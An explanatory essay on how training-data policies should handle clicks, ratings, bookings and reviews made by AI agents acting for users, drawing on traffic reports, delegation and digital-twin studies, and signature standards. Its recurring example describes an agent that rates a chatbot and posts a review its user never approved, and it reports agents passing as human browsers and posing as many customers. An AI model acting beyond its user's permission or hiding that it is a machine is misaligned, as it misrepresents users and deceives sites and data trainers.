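# How training data policies should treat AI agents that act for people

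## How human activity becomes training data, and why bots were filtered out

A delegated agent is an AI system that acts online for a particular person, with their permission. Most run on a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The model reads a web page, chooses what to click or type, checks the result, and repeats until the task is done. Meta launched one such agent, Muse, in the United States in September 2026. It runs its own browser, fills in forms, books travel and makes payments (Rijo, *AI agent traffic is now a two-company town*, 2026).

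Delegated agents leave the same traces that people do. An agent-made signal is any post, click, vote, purchase, rating or correction that a delegated agent produces. Companies that train AI systems have long learned from people's traces and tried to discard those from bots. They do this with a human/bot filter, a rule that keeps data they believe people made and drops data they believe machines made. Delegated agents don't fit either category well, because a machine takes the action but a person wanted it done.

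Ana wants a quiet hotel in Lisbon for three nights. She is the user, the person her agent acts for. The agent opens forty hotel pages, asks the booking site's chatbot about late check-in, and proposes one hotel. Ana agrees and the agent books it. When prompted to rate the site's chatbot, the agent gives it five stars without consulting her. After the stay, Ana tells the agent that the staff were kind and the street was loud until two in the morning. The agent expands this into a four-paragraph review and posts it.

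### Three routes into training

The review can reach a trainer as public text. Crawlers, programs that fetch web pages in bulk, copy it along with millions of other pages, and AI developers use the copies for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model. Pretraining is practice at prediction. The developer cuts the text into words and parts of words, shows the model a stretch of it, and has the model assign a probability to every possible next piece. An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the piece that really came next gets a slightly higher probability. After trillions of pieces the model has picked up grammar, facts and styles. It can write something that sounds like a hotel review and, if enough pages mention it, it may have absorbed that a certain street in Lisbon is loud at night. A single review changes almost nothing; a turn of phrase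 that appears in a hundred thousand reviews changes a good deal. Much of the crawling on the web now serves this stage. Cloudflare's *Content Independence Day, one year on* puts AI training at 52% of crawler requests in June 2026, up from 22% in spring 2025. (Cloudflare is a company that screens and delivers traffic for a large share of the world's websites.)

The forty page views and the booking go into a behaviour log, the site's record of what each visitor saw and did. A typical entry holds the search terms, the hotels on the results page, their order, and which ones the visitor opened or paid for. Developers train search and recommendation systems on these entries, using clicks and bookings in place of visitors' stated opinions. Roughly speaking, they treat a hotel the visitor opened as a better answer to the search than one the visitor skipped, and adjust the system until its predicted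 chance of a click or a booking matches what visitors did. Hotels with a higher predicted chance then move up the next person's results.

The five stars can end up in the tuning that follows pretraining. A newly pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Developers change this partly with worked examples, some taken from session logs (records of earlier conversations and tasks). They also use preference data, which records which model outputs somebody judged better and can include stars and thumbs-up clicks. In one common method, the developer first trains a separate reward model to score answers. If answers A and B score r_A and r_B, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), which is 50% when the scores are equal and about 73% when A is one point ahead. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit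 the recorded choices. The developer then tunes the chatbot to write answers that score well. There are far fewer of these judgements than pages in pretraining, but they affect how the model answers everybody, so a systematic error in them can do more damage than the same error on a web page.

### What the filter was for

Without a filter, some of these logs would mostly record bot activity. *BotGraph* (2019) tested a bot detector on search-engine logs in which bots made about 80% of the requests. A team of more than thirty engineers had labelled that traffic based on mouse movement, the reputation of network addresses, and whether the visitor's software could run JavaScript, the code that makes web pages interactive.

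Companies had separate reasons for filtering out bot traffic, which are easy to confuse because one rule served them all. One reason is that people have information a model lacks, such as that a street is loud or that an answer that looked right didn't work when they tried it. A program's output mostly repeats what its makers put in, and repeatedly training language models on such output risks model collapse, a loss of variety and accuracy.

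A click log works as a rough poll in which each person should count about once. A script that reloads a page ten thousand times skews the results even if its owner means no harm. *Data Preprocessing for Evaluation of Recommendation Models in E-Commerce* (2019) lists shopping bots that compare products between stores among the sources of "unwanted interactions", which skew a site's click statistics. Ana's agent, which compares hotels, closely resembles those bots. One of the paper's tests is speed, since a visitor who averages about one click or one addition to the cart per second may well be a program. *Botcha* (2021), which describes another detector, also lists unbiased training data for recommendation systems as a purpose.

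Fraud was another reason to filter out bots, since much automation exists to open fake accounts, post fake reviews or run up a competitor's advertising bill. Advertising firms tend to handle fraud and automation as one problem. Microsoft Advertising's *General and sophisticated invalid traffic filtration methodology* covers non-human clicks and suspected click fraud under a single heading, and notes that nobody can always tell what a visitor intends. Treating the two as one problem did little harm as long as the typical bot added no information, was counted many times over and was quite possibly fraudulent.

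Ana's agent is legitimate. It has her permission, it spends her money, and she sleeps in the room it books. But much of the data it produces contains little information. Ana contributed two facts to the review and the language model wrote the rest, so a developer who pretrains on that page gets two facts from Lisbon and several paragraphs of text that models can already produce. The five-star rating is one AI system's opinion of another and doesn't reflect Ana's judgement. The booking is more useful because Ana set the terms, agreed to the hotel and paid for it.

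Agent activity also distorts counts. On her own, Ana might have opened six hotel pages before she got tired. Her agent opened forty, so in a log of page views she counts nearly as much as seven people. A less visible problem is that only a small number of models run the agents. According to October 2026 figures from HUMAN Security, a firm that detects bots for websites, cited in Rijo's article, products from Meta and OpenAI sent 89% of agent requests, and Muse alone sent 59%. If the model in a popular agent tends to choose hotels with long descriptions, a million page views made for a million users may mostly reflect that one tendency.

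A site also can't easily tell from how a visitor looks whether it is a person, an honest AI agent or an attacker. *AI agents surge on protected transactions, Arkose says* (Lagonsin, 2026) summarises July to September data from Arkose Labs, which sells fraud prevention. Arkose classified 77.4% of AI agent sessions as legitimate. One agent, Instinct, uses techniques that fraudsters also use, and 96.8% of its sessions looked medium or high risk. Another, Muse, appears on networks as an ordinary Chrome browser. Arkose linked no session of either agent to an attack. A filter based on appearance could therefore discard Instinct and count Muse as a person. *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that attackers also impersonated AI agents to hide 414,210 visits to one marketplace in which they tried out stolen passwords.

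### Cloudflare's argument, and where it stops

In *Moving past bots vs. humans* (April 2026), Cloudflare proposed judging visitors to a website by their intent and behaviour rather than by whether they are human. "There are wanted bots and there are unwanted humans," it wrote. A site owner needs to know whether a visit is part of an attack, whether a crawler's load is in proportion to the readers it sends back, and whether somebody is gaming the advertisements. Knowing that a visitor is human doesn't answer these questions. Human detection also relies on the patterns people make with a keyboard, screen and browser, and those patterns have changed. Cloudflare's examples include a chief executive whose browser summarises the news, a fan who automates a ticket purchase for the hour when sales open, and a visually impaired person who uses a screen reader.

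Under Cloudflare's proposal, large operators such as search engines can sign their requests cryptographically, because reliable access matters more to them than anonymity. People and the assistants that act for them should be able to stay anonymous, and would present tokens as evidence of good conduct. Cloudflare has accepted an early version of these tokens, Privacy Pass, since 2019. A Privacy Pass token can show that its holder once solved a challenge, without letting the site link the current visit to an earlier one.

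Cloudflare's argument is convincing on whom a website should let in. Cloudflare sells that kind of screening and so has a stake in the answer, but the argument does not depend on its data. However, deciding whom to let in is different from deciding what to train on. Cloudflare sees "no meaningful difference" between an assistant that books concert tickets and a person who books them by hand. The ticket seller can agree, because it sells the seat either way, but a company that trains a recommendation system on the sale needs to know who picked the concert. If the user named the band and the date, the purchase is evidence of the user's taste. If the user asked for something fun on Friday, it is largely evidence of the agent's taste. The agent behaves equally well in both cases, and a token for solved challenges or moderate use would certify only good behaviour, so a site could adopt Cloudflare's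 whole scheme and still not know which purchases to learn from.

### How much agent traffic there is

Most of the figures on agent traffic come from firms that sell tools to detect or control agents, and the firms count different things. The lowest estimate is also one of the most recent. Packer (2026), in *Only 1 in 500 Visitors Is an AI Agent (So Far)*, counted 9.8 million visitors over 30 days and found that 0.2% were AI agents browsing for a person, while 44% were bots. Excluding the bots, about 1 visitor in 300 was an agent. Packer's company sells the detection service that produced the numbers, so a larger share would have suited it better. The sample covers only a few dozen customers, and sites that worry about bots are more likely to sign up.

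Larger numbers in the press usually include other machines. IBM's *The web's top user?* quotes Cloudflare's public counter at 57.6% bots, but that is a share of all web requests. It includes requests from simple programs that never run a page's code, which Packer leaves out. DataDome, another seller of bot protection, counted nearly 25 billion "AI agent" requests in the third quarter of 2026. *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that two Meta crawlers made about half of them. Agentic browsers, the category that includes Muse and ChatGPT's cloud browser, made 58.2 million requests in September. Three months at that level would be under 1% of the quarter's total.

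Growth from this small base is very fast. HUMAN Security's *State of Agentic Traffic* (2026) reported a 27% rise in August, and October's volume was roughly eight times August's, according to Rijo. Fortune (2026) cites HUMAN's figure of 7,851% growth for the year. HUMAN sells AgenticTrust, a product for controlling agents, so it has a commercial interest in reporting fast growth. But DataDome's count of agentic browsers also more than quadrupled between August and September, and Muse's launch explains only part of that increase. Packer doubts that anyone can extrapolate from a few months of data, which seems right.

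For someone training a model, agents' share of a particular log matters more than their share of all web traffic. HUMAN found that 85% of agent requests in October went to product and search pages and 1.9% to checkout. In August, shops received 46% of agent traffic and travel sites 16.3%. Hotel search logs should therefore be among the first to collect many agent-made signals, mostly page views, which are the weakest evidence of what a user wants. Packer also cites a Microsoft Clarity study in which a quarter of agent sessions reached checkout. That need not contradict HUMAN's figure, because HUMAN counts requests and an agent may load dozens of pages in a session before it opens one payment form.

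### What a policy can do with agent-made signals

The advertising industry has gone furthest in writing rules for automated traffic, though its rules cover which views and clicks advertisers pay for and do not address training. It excludes such traffic by default. HUMAN Security, for example, filters all declared automation, including agents from every major provider, out of its advertising products as "general invalid traffic". That category comes from the Media Rating Council (2024), the US body that accredits advertising measurement, and covers traffic that routine lists and checks can catch. The Council's rules exclude known invalid traffic from data centres but allow legitimate browsing through a virtual machine, a computer simulated on a server. Muse, which came two years later, browses from such a machine, and the rules do not make clear whether its browsing is legitimate. The Council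 plans to publish its first draft standards on AI, including invalid traffic, in early 2027, according to Rijo's *Media Rating Council sets Q1 2027 draft for first AI measurement standards* (2026).

Excluding agents also requires detecting them. Arkose found that 97.7% of legitimate agent sessions provided no verified identity. A rule that relies on verified identity would exclude the few agents that provide it and count nearly all the others as people.

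A training data policy has four options:

- Exclude agent-made signals. The trainer drops the page views, the booking, the review and the stars. The five stars that Ana never gave are gone, and so is the fact that she paid for a room and could not sleep.
- Count them as human. This takes no new work, and it already happens whenever an agent passes for a person with a Chrome browser. All forty page views go in as Ana's.
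- Keep them apart under a label. The trainer stores the signals with a note that an agent made them, leaves them out of the human data, and can study them or use them for other purposes.
- Weight them. Weighting means deciding how strongly each signal affects training. The booking might count in full, each page view at a tenth, and the stars at nothing.

Excluding agent activity from training data gives it a weight of zero, and counting it as human activity gives it a weight of one. To use a weight in between, a trainer first needs labels that show which clicks agents made.

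## When an agent's action counts as its user's own

Ana's agent made both the hotel booking and the five-star rating. Ana chose the hotel and paid for it, but she never learned that the rating existed. A log that marks both only as agent-made doesn't record this difference. A trainer needs to know what her permission covered and how much of each action was her decision.

### Answerable, author, preference

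Saying that an agent "acts for" someone combines three questions: who is answerable for the action and has to pay for it or put it right, who wrote the content, and whose preference it reveals. When people act for themselves, the answer to all three is nearly always the same person, so websites had no reason to record the answers separately. If Ana had done everything herself, she would owe the hotel the money, and the wording of her review and the chatbot's star rating would be her own. When an agent acts for her, she still owes the money, but a language model wrote most of her review, and the star rating is not her opinion.

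How far the answers drift apart depends on the degree of delegation, which is how much the user decided:

- Dictated: the user supplies the words or names the exact item, and the agent types or clicks.
- Approved after reading: the agent proposes something, and the user reads it and agrees.
- Set by standing instruction: the user states a rule once, and the agent applies it to cases the user never sees.
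- Left to the agent: the user names a goal, or nothing at all, and the agent decides.

One errand usually mixes several degrees of delegation. Ana approved the hotel, let the agent choose forty pages, and supplied two facts for a review the agent wrote. People seem to want to divide up delegation like this. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) surveyed 289 US adults about 45 everyday and work scenarios. Respondents distinguished how much of a task an AI should carry out from how much it should lead and who should have the last word. In their written answers, they tended to accept that an AI would do much of the work while they kept approval or the final decision. A single label on Ana's account or agent would therefore be too coarse, so the degree of delegation should be labeled for each action.

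### Permission, scope and honesty

A policy also has to separate delegated agents from fraudulent bots. An agent's action is legitimate if the user gave the agent permission to act, the action falls within what the user permitted, and the agent does not pass itself off as a person. An inaccurate action can still be legitimate, so an agent that books the wrong hotel by mistake has not committed fraud. Users appear to make a similar distinction. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students who used a general-purpose agent, found that the students regretted delegating when the agent did something they had not authorised, rather than when its output was wrong.

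The five-star rating fails on scope because Ana asked only for a room. If a seller has two hundred agents post praise from two hundred accounts, the seller has given permission and set the scope, but the posts fail on honesty because readers will think they come from two hundred customers.

Honesty is the hardest condition to apply. If it required agents to identify themselves with every request, nearly every agent now in use would be illegitimate, because so few provide a verified identity. A more workable rule is that an agent must not claim to be human when a person or site asks, and must not pose as several people. A legitimate action can still reveal almost nothing about the user.

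### The argument for counting agent data as human data

Somebody who wants to keep agent-made signals in the human data can argue as follows:

1. The user authorised the act.
2. An authorised act is the user's act.
3. A user's acts are evidence of the user's preferences.
4. So the record of the act is human data.

There is a reasonable case for treating what an agent does on its user's instructions as the user's own action. When an executive asks an assistant to order lunch, people regard the order as the executive's. Treating agents the same way also keeps people who cannot browse by hand represented in the data.

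People authorise errands, and an errand contains many acts. Ana would presumably have agreed to the forty page views, because they served her search, but the rating served nothing she wanted. Her silence afterwards may not amount to consent, even though she was free to check what her agent had done and object. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on this. It describes a public website of the same name where AI agents take part in group discussions for their users, often in discussions the users do not know about. Users can edit or withdraw anything their agent submitted, and a weekly email points them to the action most likely to misrepresent them. Of 91 users whose agents had submitted an opinion through the site, 8 ever revised one. Perhaps the agents were nearly always right, but it seems likelier that few people looked. Even a revision may not mean the agent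 was wrong, because the user may have had a change of mind, and users are not asked why they made it.

The law supports treating an authorised act as the user's own, at least for contracts. The Model Law on Automated Contracting, a template for national legislation from the UN's trade law commission, UNCITRAL (2025), attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed on another procedure. An unexpected outcome alone does not undo the attribution, and a contract can be valid even if no human reviewed it. Massachusetts General Court's *Section 14* similarly allows two electronic agents to form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*, existing US law on electronic transactions applies to AI agents that shop for people,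 although their mistakes raise questions about who is responsible.

Such rules settle who bears a loss. Ana pays because she chose to use an agent and the hotel cannot know what she wanted. Under the Model Law, however, the other party may not rely on an agent's action if that party knew or should have known that the user could not reasonably have expected it. A hotel could hardly insist on payment for three hundred rooms booked for a single traveller. In other cases, Ana is answerable for the booking whether or not she wanted it or knew about it, so a trainer cannot infer her preferences from the fact that she is answerable.

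The phrase "the user's acts" changes meaning partway through the argument. In step 2 it means acts the user is accountable for. In step 3 it has to mean acts the user chose, because ordinary clicks are evidence of preference only to the extent that a person with other preferences would have clicked on something else.

A rating is evidence of a user's opinion only if it depends on that opinion. Suppose that Ana, rating the chatbot herself, would give five stars with probability 0.8 if she liked it and 0.1 if she did not. A trainer who started at even odds and then saw five stars should be 8/9, or about 89%, sure that she liked it. Now suppose that her agent gives five stars 90% of the time whatever she thinks. Five stars are then equally likely whether or not she liked the chatbot, so the trainer should stay at 50%. The same is true for every user whose agent rates this way, so even a million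 such ratings would not help the trainer tell which users liked the chatbot.

The argument holds only in a narrower form. If a different decision by the user would have changed the agent's action, the record of that action is human data about the decision. Ana's booking qualifies because she saw the hotel, could have refused it, and paid.

### Five cases

| Case | Who is answerable | Who authored it | Whose preference it reveals |
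|---|---|---|---|
| A user dictates a review and the agent posts it word for word | The user | The user | The user's |
| The agent drafts a review, and the user reads and approves it | The user | Mostly the model | The user's on the main points, the model's on tone and emphasis |
| A user tells the agent once to praise punctual deliveries, and it posts a hundred reviews | The user | The model | The user's liking for punctuality, stated once |
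| The agent rates a chatbot although nobody asked it to | Disputed, since the user never permitted it | The model | The model's |
| A blind user's agent does all the browsing, and he picks from what it reads aloud | The user | The user, for anything he dictates | The user's, among the options he heard |

A trainer who treats the hundred delivery reviews as a hundred opinions counts one user's opinion a hundred times. Each review may still contain a fact about the courier. If the agent checks the delivery time, the trainer learns that a particular parcel came on time. But an agent following the rule will also praise a lamp that arrived on time but broken, which the user would not have done.

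Written instructions are an imperfect record of preferences. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) compared an AI agent that learned from people's choices with one that followed their written instructions. About three-quarters of subjects conveyed their preferences at least as well through choices. Subjects who handed their decisions to the instruction-following agent believed, on average, that it matched their preferences better, but the agent that learned from their choices was the better match. A log of someone's choices can therefore be a better record of their preferences than the instructions they wrote for their agent, even though those instructions are entirely in their own words.

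The blind user is the strongest case against excluding agents. A human/bot filter would drop everything he does online, because his agent makes every click. Yet he hears three hotels, compares them and picks one, much as a sighted user picks from a results page. Dropping Ana's agent would lose the site only some of her sessions, but dropping his would lose all of them, and the site's recommendations would reflect only customers who can see the screen.

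Counting all of his agent's traffic as human would be wrong too. He did not choose the forty pages the agent skimmed before reading out three, just as Ana did not choose hers. If he tells the agent to book whatever it likes, the booking is weak evidence of his taste. His disability does not change what we can infer from a click, but it does make it more harmful to discard the good evidence with the rest.

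### What editing does to a user's words

Dictation gives a trainer the user's own words only if the agent doesn't change them, and many people will ask it to tidy them up. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this kind of editing changes a text's meaning. The study used 86 essays on self-driving cars that university students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT, and revised by hand after receiving comments from an expert. The researchers gave the same first drafts and comments to three language models, with instructions ranging from general improvement to minimal edits or grammar fixes only. They then converted every draft into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that texts with similar content lie close together, and measured how far each revision had moved from the first draft.

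The students' revisions shifted the text a little, in various directions. The models' revisions shifted it further and mostly in the same direction, even when the models were told to make minimal edits. Those minimal edits also cut pronouns by 31–56% and increased adjectives by 40–87%. In Ana's review, that would be roughly like changing "I couldn't sleep" to a remark that light sleepers may find the area lively. One student had concluded that perhaps America was not ready for self-driving cars. A model told to fix only the grammar turned that doubt into a plan by adding "until we can implement them efficiently to truly reap their advantages".

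Style as well as content can shift those distances, so the examples of changed conclusions matter more. The expert comments reduced the models' tendency to make essays alike, which suggests that they did not cause the rewriting, even though they asked for changes. The models were small and are now more than a year old. Newer ones may follow an instruction to leave a text alone, but a trainer should check before assuming so.

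Approval is meant to catch such changes. In a separate trial, Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them access to a language model. About half of the 55 used it lightly or not at all, and their essays stayed close to those of the group without access. Among people who let the model write much of the text, the share of essays that took no side was 68.9% higher than in the group without access. These heavy users said their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied as everyone else. Participants chose how much to use the model, so people without firm views may have used it more, which would explain part of the gap. Still, if people are satisfied with a text that they say doesn't sound like them, their approval doesn't show that they would have written it.

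Fell (2026), in *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, studied approval over a longer process. Twelve people in the UK each helped build an agent to represent their views on household energy. They corrected the agent's description of them, tested it on sample questions and refined it where it went wrong. Ten of the twelve then strongly agreed that their agent represented them well. When people and agents separately answered new questions, the match was mixed. The agents never chose the neutral option, though people sometimes did. On whether to slow down car charging when renewable power runs low, whenever an agent and its user took opposite sides, the agent was in favour and the user was against. Twelve people are too few for reliable percentages, but the one-sided errors fit the pattern in the essays.

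Some of Fell's participants also preferred the agent's answer to their own and changed their minds. One had opposed automated control of appliances but, after reading the agent's answer, decided that they really objected to control by outsiders. That may well be a better statement of what they had thought all along. Still, a person can sincerely approve a text that contains an opinion that began with the model.

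### How well a model guesses what a person thinks

When the user leaves a judgment to the agent, the judgment's value as evidence depends on how well the model can predict that user. Researchers have tested this with "digital twins", language models that are given a lot of information about one person and asked to answer as that person. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest comparison between people and their twins. Each twin had its person's answers to more than 500 questions on topics including personality, finances and reasoning. The people and their twins then took part in 19 new studies with 164 measured outcomes.

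Peng and colleagues scored accuracy by how close the twin's answer was to the person's on the answer scale. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, accuracy is 0.833.

| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with the person |
|---|---|---|
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Demographics only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
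| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

A model that knew nothing about the person scored nearly as well as the twins in the accuracy column. The correlation column shows whether the twins of people who gave high answers also gave high answers, and there the personal data helped a little. On average, a twin's answers were closer to those of the model without personal data (0.175 of the scale away) than to those of its own human (0.252 away). *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) reports a similar result for accuracy, 0.757 with five hundred of a person's answers and 0.765 with demographics alone, but its sample was too small to rule out a gain in correlation.

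Twins can also match people's average response without matching individuals. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) re-examined twelve experiments on twins built from the same 500-question data. In one, a change of wording moved people's answers by 0.76 standard deviations and the twins' answers by 0.94, which is a fair match. But the correlation between how each person differed from other people and how their twin differed from other twins was 0.003. The median correlation across the experiments was 0.028.

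By their formula, if twins' answers correlate with people's at ρ, even an unlimited number of twins' answers can cut the variance of an estimated average by at most a fraction ρ². At a correlation of 0.2 that is 4%, so a thousand human answers plus any number of twins' answers give about the precision of 1,040 human answers. Newer models do somewhat better. GPT-5.4 reached a correlation of 0.222 when Wang and colleagues tested it on how Americans see the rival political party, a subject where knowing somebody's party should help a lot.

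Wang and colleagues cite a more hopeful result from an earlier study, in which agents built from both interviews and surveys predicted survey answers 86% as well as people's own earlier answers did. Peng and colleagues point out that the higher correlations in that study were calculated across questions for one person. A model can do well on that measure by predicting that each person agrees with the statements most people agree with. A recommendation system has to predict how Ana differs from other guests, so the relevant correlation is across people.

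The closest example of an unrequested rating comes from *Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The researchers built AI twins of 710 people who had talked to strangers on video calls and rated how much they liked them. The twins' ratings correlated with their owners' at 0.23 to 0.24. When asked which of two people had liked the other more, the twins were right in 53–54% of pairs, which is not distinguishable from guessing. The task is hard, since even the owners' past ratings got only 56% of pairs right. The twins also rated partners lower than people did, at 4.3 to 4.5 out of 7 compared with 6.0. When the researchers told each twin its owner's average past rating, the twins' ratings were at about the right level, but the twins mostly copied the number. When the twins were given someone else's average, their correlation with their owners fell to 0.005.

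Sounding like the user doesn't help an agent's action count as the user's own. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) built a chat system from ten years of one author's messages. People who knew the author picked it over a friend who was also impersonating the author in 7 of 10 rounds, though ten rounds are too few to rule out luck. But when Ye and colleagues tried to make their twins sound more like their owners, the twins' conversations became worse at predicting whom the owners would like.

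Twins differ somewhat from delegated agents because a twin has to guess, while Ana can tell her agent what she wants and refuse what it finds. These studies therefore measure the weakest kind of agent-made signal, the judgment that the user left to the agent, and provide little evidence about her booking.

In live use, the errors also seem to go in the same direction. On Habermolt, opinions that agents wrote unprompted averaged a similarity score of 0.745, against 0.649 for opinions written after an interview with the user on the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 unprompted opinions began with the same phrase. Low and colleagues had only 33 interview-based opinions, so the size of the gap is uncertain. If the direction of that gap holds, collecting more agents' ratings will not average the errors away, because much of the error comes from models that the agents share.

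### What an outsider can tell

All of this assumes that somebody knows how much the user decided. A website receives only the result, and Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Behind the Prompt* that in general it can never work out the user's part in it. Their example is Moltbook, a social network where every account is an AI agent and the owners' instructions are private. They conjecture that nobody can tell from a post's text, time, community, votes and replies whether a human directed it or the agent came up with it.

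Zerhoudi and colleagues support the conjecture by constructing a rival explanation for any post. If an agent wrote a post on its own initiative, its owner could instead have told it beforehand to write about that topic, in that community's style, at around that time, and the result would have looked the same. An observer therefore cannot tell which happened. They accept that real instructions range from "be helpful" to exact dictation, but they use the two extremes because an observer who cannot tell those apart cannot distinguish the degrees in between either. The reasoning does not depend on Moltbook, so it applies equally to Ana's review on a travel site. Better detectors would not help, because a detector can at most establish that a machine wrote the text.

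The argument rules out proof more clearly than it rules out evidence. An owner could have dictated a bland comment at four in the morning, but that doesn't make it likely. An observer who knew how often owners give such instructions could estimate the odds, but on Moltbook outsiders don't know this. Some posts do give hints by leaking the owner's identity or a password, but the absence of such leaks proves nothing.

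Zerhoudi and colleagues allow two exceptions. If an agent reacts to a news event faster than a person could have written and sent an instruction, the post was probably the agent's own. A slow reaction is no evidence either way, since the agent may have waited. A fast reaction rules out the owner having dictated or approved the post, but the owner may still have given a standing instruction weeks earlier, such as to comment on every earthquake.

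The other exception is disclosure, where a platform publishes the agents' instructions and an observer can compare them with the posts. This comparison would settle many cases but not all, because an owner can also steer an agent by retraining its model or giving it feedback as it works.

Large groups are easier to describe than single posts. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that a share measured over n independent accounts is off by t or more is at most 2e^(−2nt²). With 18,750 accounts, the size of one group in the study, the error stays below one percentage point with about 95% confidence. Zerhoudi and colleagues sorted accounts by signals such as reputation and a verified email address. Accounts in the top group took part in 2.31 communities on average, and those in the bottom group in 1.15. A trainer could use such differences to set aside low-quality accounts, but they do not show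 which group's owners gave more instructions, or therefore whose preferences the posts reflect.

The limit applies to outsiders such as the booking site, which cannot read the agent's own log. That log may contain what Ana typed, what her agent proposed and what she agreed to, and the agent's developer may be able to read it.

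## How a record can show that an agent acted, and for whom

The developer of Ana's agent could learn from its log that she supplied two facts and never read the finished review. The review site, and anyone who copies its pages, sees only four paragraphs of text. A provenance record, which notes where a piece of data came from and what happened to it, could carry the missing information along with the review. A trainer would need five entries:

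| Entry | Ana's review | Who knows it first-hand |
|---|---|---|
| Agent operator | The company that runs Ana's agent | The operator |
| Underlying model | Name and version of the language model that wrote the text | The operator |
| User | "u-7f3c", a pseudonym for Ana on this site only | The operator and the site |
| Degree of delegation | Ana dictated two facts (kind staff, a street loud until two). The agent chose the wording, and she did not read it before it went up | Ana and the operator |
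| Time | Ana's message: 12 October 2026, 10:41. Review posted: 10:43 | The operator for the message, the site for the posting |

With the operator's name, a trainer knows whom to ask when something looks wrong. The record should list the model separately because several operators may use the same one, and its patterns of behavior will then appear under all their names. The pseudonym lets the site count Ana once, however many pages her agent opens. The times let a trainer check whether an approval came before the action it supposedly covered.

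The closest thing to a standard format is a proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. The proposal, *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026), includes a sample record of an agent adding an event to a calendar. The record lists the agent, the user, the chain of delegation between them, the permission the agent used, and the time. It has no entry for the underlying model or for how much the user decided. The permission doesn't show how much the user decided either, because permission to write to a calendar covers both events the user dictated and events the agent thought up.

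### What a signed request proves

Sites have traditionally recognised bots by the name a program sends with each request, which anyone can copy, or by network address, which cloud companies rent out to many customers. Web Bot Auth replaces these with a cryptographic signature. The operator keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. Only the private key can make the signature, but anyone with the public key can check it. An IETF working group took up the design in September 2026, in a draft by engineers at Cloudflare and Google: Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*. For Ana's review it would work like this:

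1. The operator publishes its public key at a web address, usually a standard location on its own domain.
2. Ana talks to her agent, and the agent prepares a request that will post the review.
3. The agent's software signs parts of the request. At a minimum these are the name of the receiving site, the address of the published key, and the times at which the signature begins and expires.
4. The site fetches the public key from that address, unless it already has a copy.
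5. The site checks the signature against the key. If they match, it can log the request under that address, and can allow, slow down or block whatever comes from there.

A match proves that someone holding a key published at that address signed the request. If the address belongs to a domain the site knows, such as OpenAI's, the site can reasonably record the operator. Meunier and Major write that the signature alone does not establish who runs the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. An operator can also drop one address and switch to another.

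The site never receives what Ana told her agent in step 2. If two agents on one platform post reviews, one dictated by its user and the other unrequested, both signatures are equally valid. The designers left the user out on purpose, and they warn against keys tied to individual people because sites could use the keys to track those people.

The minimal signature doesn't cover the words of the review either. It stays valid for any page and any text sent to the same site until it expires, so somebody who intercepted it could post a different review under it. Meunier and Major recommend that it expire within 24 hours. An agent can add a digest, a short fingerprint of the content that changes if the content does, but Meunier and Major leave this optional in their draft because most automated requests only fetch pages. A training data policy should call for the digest on reviews and comments.

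Cloudflare created a category of traffic based on these signatures in August 2025. In *The age of agents*, Lee defines a "signed agent" as one that end users generally direct, that runs on a platform that signs its requests, and that follows Cloudflare's policy. Operators apply to have their agents listed, and the first four listed were ChatGPT's agent, Block's Goose, Browserbase and Anchor Browser. Cloudflare keeps a separate class of verified bots for programs such as search crawlers, which work for the company that owns them.

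That distinction helps a trainer separate traffic that may reflect users' wishes from traffic that can't. But it describes a whole platform, so Ana's booking and the five-star rating she never asked for would get the same label.

Even the operator can be hard to identify. Browserbase supplies browsers to other companies' AI products, so its signature may show that the browser came from Browserbase but not which company's agent is using it. Cloudflare solved this problem for one of its own services, URL Scanner, which runs on Cloudflare's general browser product but signs with a separate key. Other companies that rent out browsers could do the same.

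Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* objects that Cloudflare decides which agents to list, requires a minimum volume of traffic and removes inactive agents. A trainer who kept only listed agents would therefore exclude the users of small ones. The IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026) describes a file in which any agent can publish its identity, purpose, expected request rate and keys. The format allows new entries, so the file could also name the underlying model. In the slides *reCAPTCHA and Web Bots Agents* (2025), Google's bot-detection team asked for a way to recognise agents built on the same base model, but only as something "nice to have" later.

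### One account behind a shared agent

A platform's signature may stand for millions of users. Google's slides explain that if sites fighting abuse can't tell these users apart, a few bad ones spoil the reputation of all the rest. Google wanted each user's traffic kept separate under a pseudonym, but added, "We don't need or want authoritative user identity."

In *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (5 November 2026), Cloudflare argues that a site dealing with a remotely hosted agent can no longer see the person behind it. According to Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, the post describes a four-level scale of user identity and announces a coalition, Trusted Agent Delegation, to take the work to standards bodies. Cloudflare did not name the members. Its customers can already use a Hashed User ID to act against one abusive account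 without blocking everyone else on the same agent.

Lee, in *Announcing Cloudflare Account Abuse Protection*, explains how Cloudflare makes an identifier of that name, presumably the same one. When somebody signs in, Cloudflare runs the username through a hash function, which turns text into a scrambled string that is hard to reverse. A username always produces the same string on one site but a different string on another. Ana might be "7f3c" on the booking site and "b210" on the review site. Cloudflare says it doesn't log or store the username itself.

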